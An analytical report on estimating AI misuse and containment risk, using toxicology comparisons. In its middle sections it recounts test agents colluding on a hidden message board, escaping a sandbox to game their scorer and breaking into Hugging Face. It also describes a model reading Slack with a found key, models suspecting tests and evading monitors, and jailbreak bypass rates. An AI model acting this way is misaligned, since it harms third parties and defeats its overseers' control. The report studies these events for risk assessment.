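If each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so a patient attacker will probably beat a filter reported to stop 99% of attacks. Reducing the chance per attempt to one in 10,000 lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts to 1%.

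In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. For a budget of *n* attempts, Astra passes only if it avoids giving harmful help in all of them. OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers that protect it in production, so the result covers just one of the safeguards an attacker would face.

If attempts are not independent, the formula can overestimate or underestimate how many attackers succeed. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every attacker has an independent 1% chance on each attempt, so 63% of them would succeed within 100 attempts. It could also mean that one attacker in 100 knows a method that always works and the other 99 never succeed. The share who succeed would then stay at 1% even after 100 attempts each. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts.

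Account bans also lower an attacker's chance of success. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker who keeps trying would succeed before being banned only about 17% of the time. With five accounts used one after another, the chance rises to about 60%. Bans are therefore less effective when a banned person can easily open another account.

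Attackers' successes are also not independent, because one person can publish a working method for everyone else to use. Exposure would then be low for months and rise sharply until the developer fixed the problem. An assessor who multiplied the number of attackers by a fixed success rate would overlook this.

### A safety case built on attackers' effort

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reasoning in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, a hypothetical developer hires a red team to get harmful answers from the protected AI system and measures how much effort this takes, including replacing banned accounts. The developer then enters that measurement into a model of how many people attempt a harmful project, how long they persist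 and how likely they are to succeed.

The argument assumes that safeguards can reduce harm even if attackers can beat them. Attackers who spend time getting answers have less time for the rest of the project, and some will give up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year attempt a certain attack. One would succeed without AI and five with an unprotected model, so the model adds four successes. The attack requires 50 harmful answers, and the red team takes an average of ten hours to obtain each one. If only a tenth of the attackers would spend the 500 hours needed, the protected model adds 0.4 successes a year.

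If someone then publishes a method that cuts the time to 15 minutes an answer, the total time falls to 12.5 hours. Perhaps 95% of attackers would spend that long, and the model would add successes at a rate of 3.8 a year. The total for the year is about 0.5 added successes if the developer fixes the problem in two weeks, and about 2.1 if the fix takes six months. Clymer and his co-authors therefore want the developer to keep red-teaming after release, update the estimate, and respond before the risk passes a limit set in advance.

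This method makes the assumptions explicit, but some are hard to check. Nobody knows how many people would attempt the attack, and a hired red team may be better or worse than the real attackers. Attackers who persist are also likely to be more capable than those who give up. If the most persistent tenth would succeed 20% of the time with the model's help and 5% without it, the protected model adds 1.5 successes a year instead of 0.4. The calculation covers only misuse through the developer's service, so theft of the model and accidents during testing need separate estimates.

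### Vetted access and theft

Vetted users in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme get help with exploit tasks nearly every time, so the company limits exposure mainly by restricting how many people have access. OpenAI first gave access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In June 2026 the US government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for roughly 100 American organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*.

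If 100 organisations had 50 users each, and criminals took over one account in 1,000 each year, they would gain five accounts a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small programme could give attackers more access than a large public service with strong safeguards. Reducing the number of users can also hurt defenders, who need the models too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to analyse the July break-in for the company because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its vetted-access programme.

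Theft of the weights is probably much rarer than a jailbreak, but it's harder to remedy because a developer can't retrieve a copied file the way it can fix a weak filter. If the chance of theft is 1% a year, it is about 5% over five years, and most of the harm could come long after the theft. OpenAI encrypts the saved copies of Astra and restricts access to them for this reason. The chance of theft is hard to estimate because there are few known cases and a company might not notice one.

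### GLM-5.3

Publishing a model's weights has much the same effect as having them stolen, except that anyone can get a copy. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had specifically trained to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested safety controls, and gave access only to selected security partners in the meantime. It then released the 320-billion-parameter model under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

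*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests for Anthropic in which simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. At a 64% success rate, an attacker who made two independent attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time.

GLM-5.3 is also a capable hacker. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain. Z.ai's figures show a larger gap with the newer Mythos 5, which scored 78.0% to GLM-5.3's 54.4% on the same benchmark (Baptista and Chen). Anthropic and Z.ai probably scored the benchmark differently, because Anthropic's counts include only complete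 exploits. In a separate evaluation by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

| | GLM-5.3 | Claude models open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's simple attacks on the safeguards | Succeeded 64% to 100% of the time | Did not succeed |
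| Can a user remove the safeguards? | Yes, with a downloaded copy | Only after stealing the weights |
| Can the developer ban a user or withdraw the model? | Only on its own service | Yes |

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But SaferAI, an outside nonprofit, found a similar contrast between earlier models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Simple attacks on Claude failed, but better ones might still work. Testers had already found a way to get an exploit by combining Fable 5.1 with a weaker model.

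The bypass rate matters most for people who use GLM-5.3 through someone else's service. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards for about $1,200, according to Vonk. That is a small expense for a criminal group, so the guardrails-off score applies to downloaded copies.

Open models also limit how much a closed model's safeguards can achieve. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, strong safeguards on a closed model mostly delay attackers' access to its current abilities. The delay can still help if defenders use it to fix flaws. Open models can also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July break-in after the commercial models refused.

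### The Hugging Face break-in

Nobody had to bypass any safeguards in that attack, because OpenAI had turned some of them off to run ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working exploit. Agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could get software packages from Artifactory, a service OpenAI ran inside its research network.

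The incident began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agent tried to break out through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of the activity.

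A month later, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call responders advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared password the agents had been using, and blocked the paths they had exploited. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents understood how important the message board was.

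On 8 July OpenAI started new ExploitGym experiments with tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next. Agents soon set up a new message board, and about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved.

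The agents wanted to trick the program that scored them. Late on 9 July, one of them got through OpenAI's network controls by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. On 10 July, another found working Hugging Face passwords or access keys exposed online and posted them on the board. The agents hoped Hugging Face's files would reveal how the scoring worked. OpenAI (2026) at first described the aim as stealing the test's solutions, but Wijk and his co-authors found that learning about the scorer seemed to be the stronger motive.

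On 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential data. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They had concluded that it was out of scope and unethical, but continued because it might help the group. Over the next two days they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got administrator-level access to at least one group of servers and used people's accounts on other services.

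An internal research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and never meant to release it. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use with guardrails, also took part. One of them ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied private data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July other agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems and set off an alert. While investigating, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably the attackers. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

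Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. However, it had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and report the attack to the police. The harm was modest for such a deep break-in, but it fell on a company that had not agreed to take part in the test.

### Would the normal safeguards have prevented it?

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded from tests it ran afterwards that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. Its technical report gives three kinds of evidence. The classifiers that screen customers' cyber requests would have flagged the ExploitGym work as dangerous. In a new test, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced agents' attempts to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. A reviewing model that checks risky actions would have flagged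 most of the dangerous actions in each attack record that OpenAI tested.

The first result is convincing for cases where a customer asks a public model to do ExploitGym tasks, because the classifiers would probably stop the work before it became an attack. It is less reassuring about agents that misbehave during ordinary work. The behaviour that led to the message board first appeared in a spreadsheet task, and a filter might not flag such a request, though it could still catch the agent's later actions.

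OpenAI described the hundredfold reduction as preliminary and wrote that the rate "can" drop that much. The same reduction would cut the 1,200 agents on the message board to 12. Twelve agents might never have found one another, so the attack could have failed to start. But it took only one agent to find and share the Hugging Face credentials.

The review evidence shows that the system would have detected the attack, but not that it would have prevented it. OpenAI's staff detected suspicious activity on 27 June and let the test continue. CSIS notes that the company fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training after the July outage, and that agents rebuilt the message board within days. In production, the reviewing model can do more than issue a warning. It can block an action or ask the user to confirm it, although confirmation offers less protection if the user approves requests without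 reading them.

Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed these results. Checking the company's report was outside the scope of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues. The evidence makes it likely that production safeguards would have stopped this attack, but it doesn't show that they would stop every attack by a similar group of agents.

Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a commentary for *Fortune* that policies focused on public release overlook how companies use their most advanced models internally. She compared AI companies with chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly germs, whose internal work regulators also oversee. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told *Fortune* (2026) that the attack was unintended, had no human in the loop and "caused real-world harm". On this view, an unprotected test is a form of deployment,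 because the agents were working on real computers and only a sandbox separated them from everyone else's.

One can reasonably object to calling a test a deployment. OpenAI disabled the safeguards to find out what protections its models needed, and the agents had no customers. If regulators treated each test like a product launch, companies might test less and know less about their models. California's law on advanced AI makes a similar distinction, excluding this kind of safety test from its reporting rules, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

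But the purpose of a test doesn't change what happens to a third party when containment fails. Toxicologists would not leave factory workers out of an exposure assessment because the factory makes samples for safety studies. OpenAI's statement is about its customers, but Hugging Face was harmed through a test that deliberately left out the customers' safeguards. An assessor who accepts the statement still has to add that route to the estimate.

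California took a similar view of responsibility when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and described it as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit targets a problem that every major AI lab faces (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That reply is a reason for more concern when estimating exposure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests, and the UK institute had its own incident the same month.

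For this route, the assessor has to estimate how often containment fails, and the repeated-attempts calculation applies again. If a sandbox fails for one agent in 10,000, a test with 10,000 independent agents has a 63% chance of at least one escape. The agents in July were not independent, because they shared what they found. After the first agent reached the internet, the others could use its method.

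## Checking the estimate against evidence from use

The assessor's estimate depends on test results, corrections and guesses about attackers, any of which could be badly wrong. The assessor should therefore compare it with what happens when people use the product. Toxicologists have published comparisons between animal results and human harm since at least 1962. OpenAI has begun to do something similar by forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release and then checking the forecast.

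### How often animal tests have predicted human harm

In *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals*, Olson, Betton and colleagues (2000) collected 221 cases in which a drug had harmed people during its development. Each harm was serious enough to end the drug's development, limit its dose, require monitoring or restrict who could take it. The cases involved 150 drugs from 12 companies. In about 70% of them, animal tests had shown harm in the same organ system. Tests on dogs, monkeys and other non-rodents had shown it in 63% of cases, and tests on rodents in 43%. Animal tests predicted harm to the blood best (91%) and harm to the skin worst (about 36%).

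The survey covered only drugs that had harmed people, so it couldn't count false alarms, and the 70% doesn't show how often animal tests are right overall. A test that predicted every kind of harm for every drug would have scored 100%. The companies' own staff also decided what counted as a match, and diarrhoea in an animal could apparently count as a warning of nausea in people. Higher doses probably wouldn't have prevented most of the misses, because about 90% of the animal studies that missed a harm had already reached doses that made the animals ill.

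Animal tests have done much worse at predicting the harms that led companies to withdraw drugs already on sale. Olson and colleagues cite two earlier reviews of such drugs, in which the harm had shown up in animal data in 4 of 24 cases and 6 of 114. These harms are usually rare and unrelated to dose, so a study of a few dozen animals is unlikely to reveal them. Animal tests can appear to predict 70% of human harm or 5%, depending on which cases a researcher collects.

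Research on cancer has the same problem. Allen, Crump and Shipp (1988), in *Correlation between carcinogenic potency of chemicals in animals and humans*, estimated how strongly 23 chemicals cause cancer in animals and in people. The two sets of estimates correlated as highly as 0.9, which the paper presents as support for using animal data to quantify human risk. The National Research Council accepted that the rankings were similar but warned of substantial errors in predicting the potency of any one chemical. Such errors can be a hundredfold or more. The correlation can still be high because carcinogens differ so much in potency. If one chemical is a million times as potent as another, a hundredfold error in either estimate leaves them in the right order.

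A correlation can also come from the design of the test. Freedman, Gold and Slone (1993), in *How tautological are inter-species correlations of carcinogenic potency?*, describe how this happens with rats and mice. If no control animals develop tumours, the result is significant only if at least 5 of 50 dosed animals do, and nobody can calculate a finite potency if all 50 do. Under a simple model in which one event can start a cancer, the potency multiplied by the maximum tolerated dose must then be between about 0.1 and 3.9. That range is narrow compared with how much the maximum tolerated dose varies between chemicals. Since this dose is usually similar in rats and mice, their estimated potencies will be similar too, even if the tumours have different causes. This can't fully explain the match with people, whose exposures mostly don't come from such tests.

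The result is less impressive for a different set of substances. *Animal to human translation* (2019), by Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, includes a study of 287 registered drugs in which the rodent cancer results agreed with the human evidence for only 146. Allen and his co-authors had chosen chemicals with fairly strong evidence of causing cancer in people or animals and enough data to estimate potency in both, and few new chemicals meet those conditions.

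### What a clean animal result is worth

*A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) compared animal and human findings for 7,565 drugs, including false alarms. It used likelihood ratios, which show how much a test result should change the odds of harm. For small-molecule drugs, the ratio for a shortage of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, is 16.1. If 10% of these drugs cause the shortage in people, finding it in animals raises the chance that a drug does so from 10% to 64%. For the vague category "hepatotoxicity" (liver damage), the ratio is only 2.2, so a finding in animals would raise a 10% chance to 20%.

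A clean result changes the odds much less. For most individual effects it divides them by less than three, so a 10% chance would still be about 4% or more. For broad categories of harm it hardly changes them. An earlier study of 182 drugs, which Liu and Fan cite, need not contradict this, although it found that a clean animal result correctly predicted a clean human one 86% of the time. If only 14% of drugs cause a particular harm, a coin toss would also be right in 86% of the cases where it came up "safe".

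The study may make clean results look less informative than they are. Liu and Fan counted an effect as absent if the databases had no record of it, although in some cases nobody may have looked for it. They also excluded reports made after a drug went on sale, because these vary in quality. The study therefore omits much of the evidence on rare harms, which animal tests predict worst.

The National Academies were sceptical of most such comparisons. In 2023 they found 32 systematic reviews of how well animal and human results agree, and set aside 18 for critically low quality. They advised caution about Olson and colleagues' survey because it used a convenience sample (cases chosen because the data were available). They also warned that, when comparing how animals and people break down chemicals, someone who knows the literature can easily pick a set with high or low agreement, even unintentionally.

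They concluded that animal tests generally detect obvious harms, such as malformations and cancer, but are less reliable for harms such as damage to a developing brain. For example, rodents exposed to certain flame retardants performed differently in a water maze, and children with tenfold higher exposure had IQs about 3.7 points lower. Both results suggest harm to learning, but nobody can convert a rat's time in a maze into IQ points.

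### Harms that animal tests missed

In 1957 the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. Rodents had survived enormous doses. By the time the company withdrew the drug in Germany in November 1961, it had caused severe malformations, especially of the limbs, in thousands of babies. Most estimates put the worldwide total above 10,000. The company had not adequately tested the drug in pregnant animals, but tests in pregnant rats and mice would probably have missed the limb defects because these species rarely develop them. Researchers later produced similar defects in rabbits and monkeys. In 2018, scientists reported that thalidomide makes human and rabbit cells, but not mouse cells, destroy a protein involved in limb development.

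Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, passed its tests in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. The animals took much larger doses than patients later did, without comparable liver damage. In 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave the drug to 15 patients in a trial planned to last six months. They stopped in the thirteenth week, after a patient developed liver failure. Seven patients eventually did, of whom five died and two survived after liver transplants. Fialuridine damages mitochondria, which produce most of a cell's energy. Later work found that a protein carries the drug into mitochondria in human cells but not in mouse cells, so, as with TGN1412, the animals lacked something the harm depended on.

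Human evidence that arsenic causes cancer came before the animal evidence. Studies of people who drank contaminated water or breathed arsenic at work linked it to cancers of the skin, lung and bladder, but for decades standard rodent studies mostly failed to show a link. In 2003 Michael Waalkes and colleagues gave arsenic to pregnant mice in their drinking water. The offspring received no more after birth, but as adults they had more tumours in the liver, lungs and other organs. Standard cancer studies start with young animals, so they miss exposure in the womb.

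Arsenic also helps explain the claim that every adequately tested human carcinogen causes cancer in at least one animal species. When researchers already know that a substance causes cancer in people, they have a reason to keep changing the test until animals develop cancer, and can call the earlier negative tests inadequate. With a new chemical, they don't know whether a negative result means that the chemical is harmless or that they used the wrong test.

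### The extrapolator's circle

In all three cases, researchers could explain afterwards why the animals had been misleading. The philosopher Daniel Steel asks in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) how they could have known beforehand. To trust a rat as a model for people, a toxicologist needs to know that rats and people respond to the chemical in similar ways. But a toxicologist who already knew how people respond wouldn't need to test rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

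He answers that researchers can learn enough about people to justify the comparison without knowing the final result. They first work out, step by step, how the chemical causes harm in the animal. They then compare the animal with people at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. They can often skip the early steps, because an early difference that affects the outcome should also produce a difference later.

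One of Steel's examples is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould that causes liver cancer in rats at doses mice can tolerate. The liver turns some of it into a substance that binds to DNA and the rest into less harmful products. Researchers can compare how much of the poison ends up bound to DNA in each species, without comparing every enzyme involved or waiting for human cancers. If people are closer to rats than to mice on that measure, rats are probably the better guide.

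The method depends on knowing which steps matter, and before the fialuridine trial nobody knew to compare the protein that carries the drug into mitochondria. It can also fail if the chemical causes harm by a route that bypasses the step being compared. DEHP, for example, caused liver tumours even in mice without the receptor that was supposed to explain them. Even when the method works, it is better at showing whether a chemical can harm people than how many it will harm, because several small differences between species can combine into a large difference in the dangerous dose.

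AI developers have a milder version of this problem. They test the same model that people will use, but they don't know whether the test resembles real use. Once a model is deployed, they can simulate its work and compare the simulation with what the model actually does. If the two match, they have some reason to trust a simulation of the next model.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

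OpenAI calls its version of this deployment simulation. The procedure in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
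4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, for example, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. When the rate of a behaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

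For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simpler forecast did about as well overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 behaviours, and its average score was no better. Of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, the simulation was closer for 8. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change.

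The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and compared the results with its real behaviour. They traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, and estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

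The same language model graded the simulated and the real replies, so this check can't reveal errors in the grading. If the model couldn't recognise some kind of deception, it would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would look accurate even though both rates were too low. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial testing for such rare behaviour.

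OpenAI and other developers usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. When OpenAI replaced its own data with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is probably still accurate enough for an outsider to notice that a developer's forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

### Simulating Astra's work inside OpenAI

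Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent changes files and uses other programs. Running its commands again on live systems could also cause damage. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate those programs' responses, using a copy of the files and a record of the original run. In an earlier trial with GPT-5.4, a judge comparing a simulated run with a real one mistook the simulation for the real run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model didn't have the files and the record, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

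Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used this method on 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. It removed the model's final turn from each conversation and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn. A monitor read the models' reasoning and rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without permission. Level 4 covers actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

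Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few flags, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra did worse on one kind of behaviour, searching for passwords and other credentials. In one severe case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

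The simulation has several weaknesses as a forecast. It was somewhat less realistic for Astra than in the earlier trial, since the judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. That is reassuring, but the exclusion would miss any task in which a model suspected a test without writing it down.

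Each result also covers only the last turn of a task. A new model might have done something harmful earlier, or taken the task in a direction the older model never tried. The Hugging Face break-in developed over weeks as agents left messages for one another, and replaying final turns separately would not reproduce that. OpenAI considers the results more useful for judging risk inside the company than risk to the public, who use the model for different work.

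### Why Sol scored 56% in one test and 0.135% in another

Sol's 0.135% is compatible with the decoy test described earlier, in which it attacked a forbidden target 56% of the time, because the two tests differed in almost every respect. OpenAI calls the decoys honeypots, and the system card gives a nearly identical rate of 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort.

| | Honeypot test | Simulated internal work |
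|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The hardest hacking problems in ExploitGym | Past coding tasks from OpenAI staff |
| Opportunity to misbehave | A forbidden target planted in every task | Whatever came up in the work |
| Protections | No production cyber safeguards | Codex's production software and instructions |
| Part of the task tested | The whole attempt | The final turn |
| What counted | A substantial attack on the planted target | Any behaviour rated 3 or higher |
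| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 0.135% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 0.063% |

The honeypot figure is about 400 times the simulated one, but most of the difference could come from opportunity rather than from OpenAI's safeguards. The rate of severe misbehaviour depends on how often tasks present opportunities like those in the honeypot tests and how often the model takes them. Suppose Sol took 55.4% of these opportunities, with or without safeguards, and never misbehaved severely in any other way. Its overall rate would then be 0.135% if about one task in 410 contained such an opportunity. That frequency is plausible for ordinary coding work, so the two results don't show whether the safeguards had any effect.

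The honeypot result is the better guide to what Sol might do if someone ran it without safeguards on nearly impossible hacking problems, as OpenAI did in July 2026. The 0.135% figure is much closer to the relevant rate for ordinary coding by OpenAI's staff, but an assessor shouldn't apply it to hacking tests.

Astra's results show the opposite error. Astra never attacked the honeypots, so someone who saw only that test might have expected no severe misbehaviour in ordinary work, but the simulation produced 34 flags. The severe cases included using a service's secret key and changing a deployment script to accept an unreviewed branch of code. A test with two planted services couldn't reveal this kind of behaviour.

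### What zero flags at the highest level allows

Neither Astra nor Sol received a level 4 flag. By the 3/*n* rule, zero cases in 54,218 tasks gives an upper limit of about 5.5 per 100,000 tasks, with 95% confidence. If OpenAI's staff gave Astra a million similar tasks a year (an invented number), that limit would allow up to about 55 cases a year.

This limit applies only if OpenAI's monitor misses nothing. If it catches half of the real cases, the limit doubles to 11 per 100,000, and if it catches one in ten, the limit rises to 55. The monitor's catch rate is hard to estimate because it has only ever given a level 4 rating by mistake or in artificial tests. A model following a harmful plan would also have a reason to hide it, and Astra can sometimes evade monitors when OpenAI tells it to. OpenAI could narrow the range by planting realistic examples of level 4 behaviour among ordinary tasks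 and measuring how many the monitor catches. Even then, the monitor might do worse on real cases that nobody had imagined.

### Misuse reports and incident records

Replaying staff coding tasks doesn't show how criminals use a model, so assessors rely mainly on developers' investigations for evidence of misuse. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had pretended to be doing legitimate security testing and split the work into harmless-looking pieces. The case shows that the safeguards in use at the time could fail against a capable group, but it doesn't show how often they failed.

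Many of the best-documented incidents of 2026 involved developers' or evaluators' own agents. The AI Security Institute's record is unusually informative because it gives both the number of affected runs (10) and the total (122). California's lawsuit against OpenAI mentions 80 known incidents, but calculating a rate would also require the number of opportunities agents had to cause an incident. The total also leaves out any incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed.

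Medical researchers have studied underreporting for much longer. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how often doctors and others report harmful drug reactions to the authorities. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, so the true number was about 17 times the reported one. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which implies a multiplier of about 6 to 50. There is no comparable body of research on AI incidents, so applying the drug figures to the 80 known incidents would be a guess, but the range shows that a raw count is a poor guide to the total.

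Many incidents can occur without any being reported. If each incident independently has a 6% chance of being reported, a year with 48 incidents still has a 5% chance of producing no reports.

Some incidents are recorded without the correct cause. The July break-in at Hugging Face might still be attributed to an unknown group if OpenAI hadn't been investigating an alert about its own systems. Criminals who succeed with a model's help have little reason to disclose it.

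Underreporting also distorts comparisons between models. A developer can monitor accounts on its own service and report the misuse it finds, but it can't see what people do with downloaded weights. An assessor who compared reports alone could conclude that open models are misused less, even though nobody is watching most of their use. Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If a company goes from catching 10% of misuse to catching 20%, its reports double even if misuse stays the same.

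Reports can exaggerate the harm from AI too. A developer may describe an attack as AI-enabled even though the attackers would have succeeded without the model. People also look harder for incidents after a well-known case, so a rise in reports in autumn 2026 might partly reflect increased attention after the July case.

Developers can get better evidence by searching a defined set of records than by waiting for reports. Anthropic did this with its 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. Because the number of records is known, the result is easier to interpret than a list of reports, but a search can miss cases, as a monitor can.

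Incident records are better at showing that an estimate is too low than that it is too high, because some incidents may go unreported. Suppose that in early 2026 an assessor had expected agents to escape from a developer's or evaluator's test and attack an outside organisation about once in ten years across the industry. The incidents that became public that summer would have been enough to show that this estimate was too low, however many others went unreported. If the assessor had instead expected 100 such incidents in a year and only ten had become public, the estimate could still have been right, because the other 90 might have gone unreported.

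## Writing the risk judgment and deciding on it

The assessor now has several estimates, some measured and some little better than guesses, and must combine them into a judgment that someone can act on. The simplest way is to multiply them.

### An invented case

Every number in this example is invented. A company offers the public a model that can take over small company networks when its safeguards are off. The assessor wants to know how much damage malicious users of the protected model will do in a year:

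expected harm = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance of success given the ability × share of targets without effective defence × harm per success

The last column shows how the total changes when one term goes from its low to its high value and the other four stay at their middle values. (The middle value is the square root of low times high.)

| Term | Low | High | High divided by low | Total harm per year |
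|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | $0.57 million to $5.7 million |
| Chance of getting past the safeguards for a whole attack | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | $0.18 million to $18 million |
| Chance of success given the ability, on an undefended network | 30% | 90% | 3 | $1.0 million to $3.1 million |
| Share of targets without effective defence | 20% | 60% | 3 | $1.0 million to $3.1 million |
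| Harm per success | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 | $0.57 million to $5.7 million |

With all five terms at their middle values, the total is $1.8 million a year. It ranges from $6,000 with all five low to $540 million with all five high, a 90,000-fold difference. That range is too wide if the errors are unrelated, because five independent guesses are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high. If the assessor is 90% sure of each term's range, the 90% range for the total is roughly $97,000 to $34 million. The average outcome is about $9 million, five times the middle outcome, because a few very bad outcomes pull it up.

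Most of the spread in the total comes from the chance of getting past the safeguards. A guardrails-off test measures only the chance of success given the ability, which has one of the two narrowest ranges. Even if more such tests measured that chance exactly, the top of the range for the total would still be about 310 times the bottom, down from 350. If tests with the safeguards on cut the uncertainty about getting past them from a hundredfold to threefold, the ratio would fall to about 43.

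### What the product leaves out

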